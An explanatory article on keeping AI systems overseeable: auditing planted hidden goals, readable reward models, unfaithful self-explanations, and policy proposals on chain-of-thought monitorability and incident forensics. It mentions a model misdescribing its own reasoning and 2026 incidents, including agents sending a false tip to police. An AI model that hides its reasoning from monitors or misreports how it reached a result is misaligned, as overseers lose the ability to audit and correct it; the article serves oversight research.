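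This is encouraging for a developer's own auditors and discouraging for outsiders, who usually have the fourth team's access. The test also favoured the auditors, because the teams knew there was something to find and the training data included documents that described the flaws. Taylor, a researcher at AISI, writes in a personal assessment that auditors can usually find hidden goals planted by researchers if the model has some awareness of them. Problems the model is unaware of are usually much harder to catch. An ordinary bias in a reward model is probably one of the harder cases, because no document describes it and auditors can't question a model that outputs only a number.

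Sparse-feature reward models try to make the number itself readable. They translate the last hidden state into a large set of features, of which only a few are active for any answer, and calculate the score as a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_n f_n

Here f₁ is how strongly the first feature is active and w₁ is its learned weight. For example, a score of 2.1 might consist of 1.5 for citing sources, 1.0 for clear structure and −0.4 for evasiveness. The score is calculated only from these features, so the breakdown can't be a rationalisation. If structure counts for too much, a developer can reduce its weight.

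The labels are less certain than the arithmetic. People or other models name each feature after looking at examples that activate it, so a feature named "cites sources" might respond to anything in brackets. The breakdown also doesn't show how the network computed each feature. In the grant example, an auditor might see that a feature for "income too high" lowered the score, but not that the model had read $14,000 as $41,000. With these models, auditors can therefore find a bad preference more easily than a bad calculation.

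Auditors can instead ask the model to explain itself afterwards, which is easier, but such explanations have a poor record. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition when it had used a different one, and the interpreter for LatentGRM produced fluent evaluations that could contain mistakes. A reconstructed explanation still gives the auditor a guess to test and so a place to start. If it gives the applicant's income as the reason for a low score, the auditor can change the income and see whether the score rises.

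Combining these methods helps auditors more than using any one alone, but it doesn't yet make up for what they would lose if models stopped writing out their reasoning. AISI found that companies are starting to use simple probes in some products, but that more advanced methods of reading hidden states are not mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

### What institutions ask for

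That assessment comes from *Loss of Oversight*, the institute's May 2026 report, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, universities and non-profit organisations. They conclude that oversight now depends on properties of AI systems, including readable reasoning, that are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. The experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason in hidden states will replace those that reason in text. UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, adds that developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so some oversight could disappear without anyone noticing.

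The institute asks developers to measure what their models can do in a single forward pass and to forecast how this will change. Otherwise, a safety argument that relies on readable reasoning could stop being true without anyone withdrawing it. It also asks them to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, to leave the most informative signals out of training so that they stay independent, and to keep logs detailed enough for investigators to reproduce worrying behaviour. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defined oversight to include understanding an incident after it has happened.

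The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, has asked for similar measures. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish standard tests of how readable and faithful their models' reasoning is. Until interpretability offers comparable insight, the forum also favours architectures that need written reasoning.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is more specific. Redwood asks companies to report the "opaque serial depth" of their models, which is roughly how many sequential steps a model can compute without passing anything through readable text. A looped transformer would have a higher figure than an ordinary one with the same layers. Companies could also report whether a new design improves no-CoT ability by more than its general ability would predict. Outside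 experts would verify the reports, which would cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood accepts that this would disclose some trade secrets, but suggests that outsiders could verify the figures by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish the results of monitorability tests alongside their models. Constantin reports that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers submit these results to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The regulator can then question the results, but outside researchers benefit only if someone publishes them.

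LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that American state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't say what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A developer could report an incident on time and have no transcripts to show. If the model reasons without writing it out, even complete transcripts might not be enough. Investigators would also need the exact version of the model and its inputs to run it again and examine its hidden states. In the Hugging Face case, investigators could not even query the main model.

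Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize. They start from the incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in and a false tip that Anthropic agents sent to a real police department.

The argument that unwritten reasoning weakens accountability is strongest where responsibility depends on fault. To decide whether a developer was careless, a court may need to know whether the agent misunderstood an instruction, followed a bad one or pursued something nobody had asked for, and whether the developer could have noticed in time. But the law can also make a company pay for harm regardless of fault, as it often does with defective products, and then the victim doesn't need to know the agent's reasons. Unwritten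 reasoning wouldn't weaken that kind of accountability, but it would still make a second incident harder to prevent.

### The price of a written record

Delaney, Guest and Araujo call the cost of keeping reasoning readable a "monitorability tax" in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They note that developers might get similar performance for less money by giving up reasoning in human language, so a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable could be at a disadvantage.

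Writing out its reasoning can make a reward model much slower. At the speeds that Jiao and colleagues measured, a 7B scalar model would take about four hours to score a million examples one after another. The 7B version of RM-R1, which writes out its reasoning, would take 59 days on the same hardware. Developers who need millions of scores during training have a strong reason to choose the scalar model, particularly for chat, where written reasoning adds little accuracy. A city that decides a few thousand grant applications a year has no such reason, because five seconds per application is a negligible delay and a wrongly rejected applicant could lose a great deal.

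Developers can also have the writing judge check a random 1% of the million examples, which would add about 14 hours to the silent judge's four. Its critiques could show where the silent scores tend to be wrong, but not why the silent judge gave those scores, because the critiques would contain another model's reasons.

Wu and colleagues' system saves money differently, by writing out its reasoning only when the judge's immediate verdict is uncertain. Written reasoning improves accuracy most in those cases, but this approach leaves no written reasons for confident mistakes, which made up about 1.8% of the 8B system's verdicts on RM-Bench. An auditor would do better to have the system also write out its reasoning on a random sample of the confident cases.
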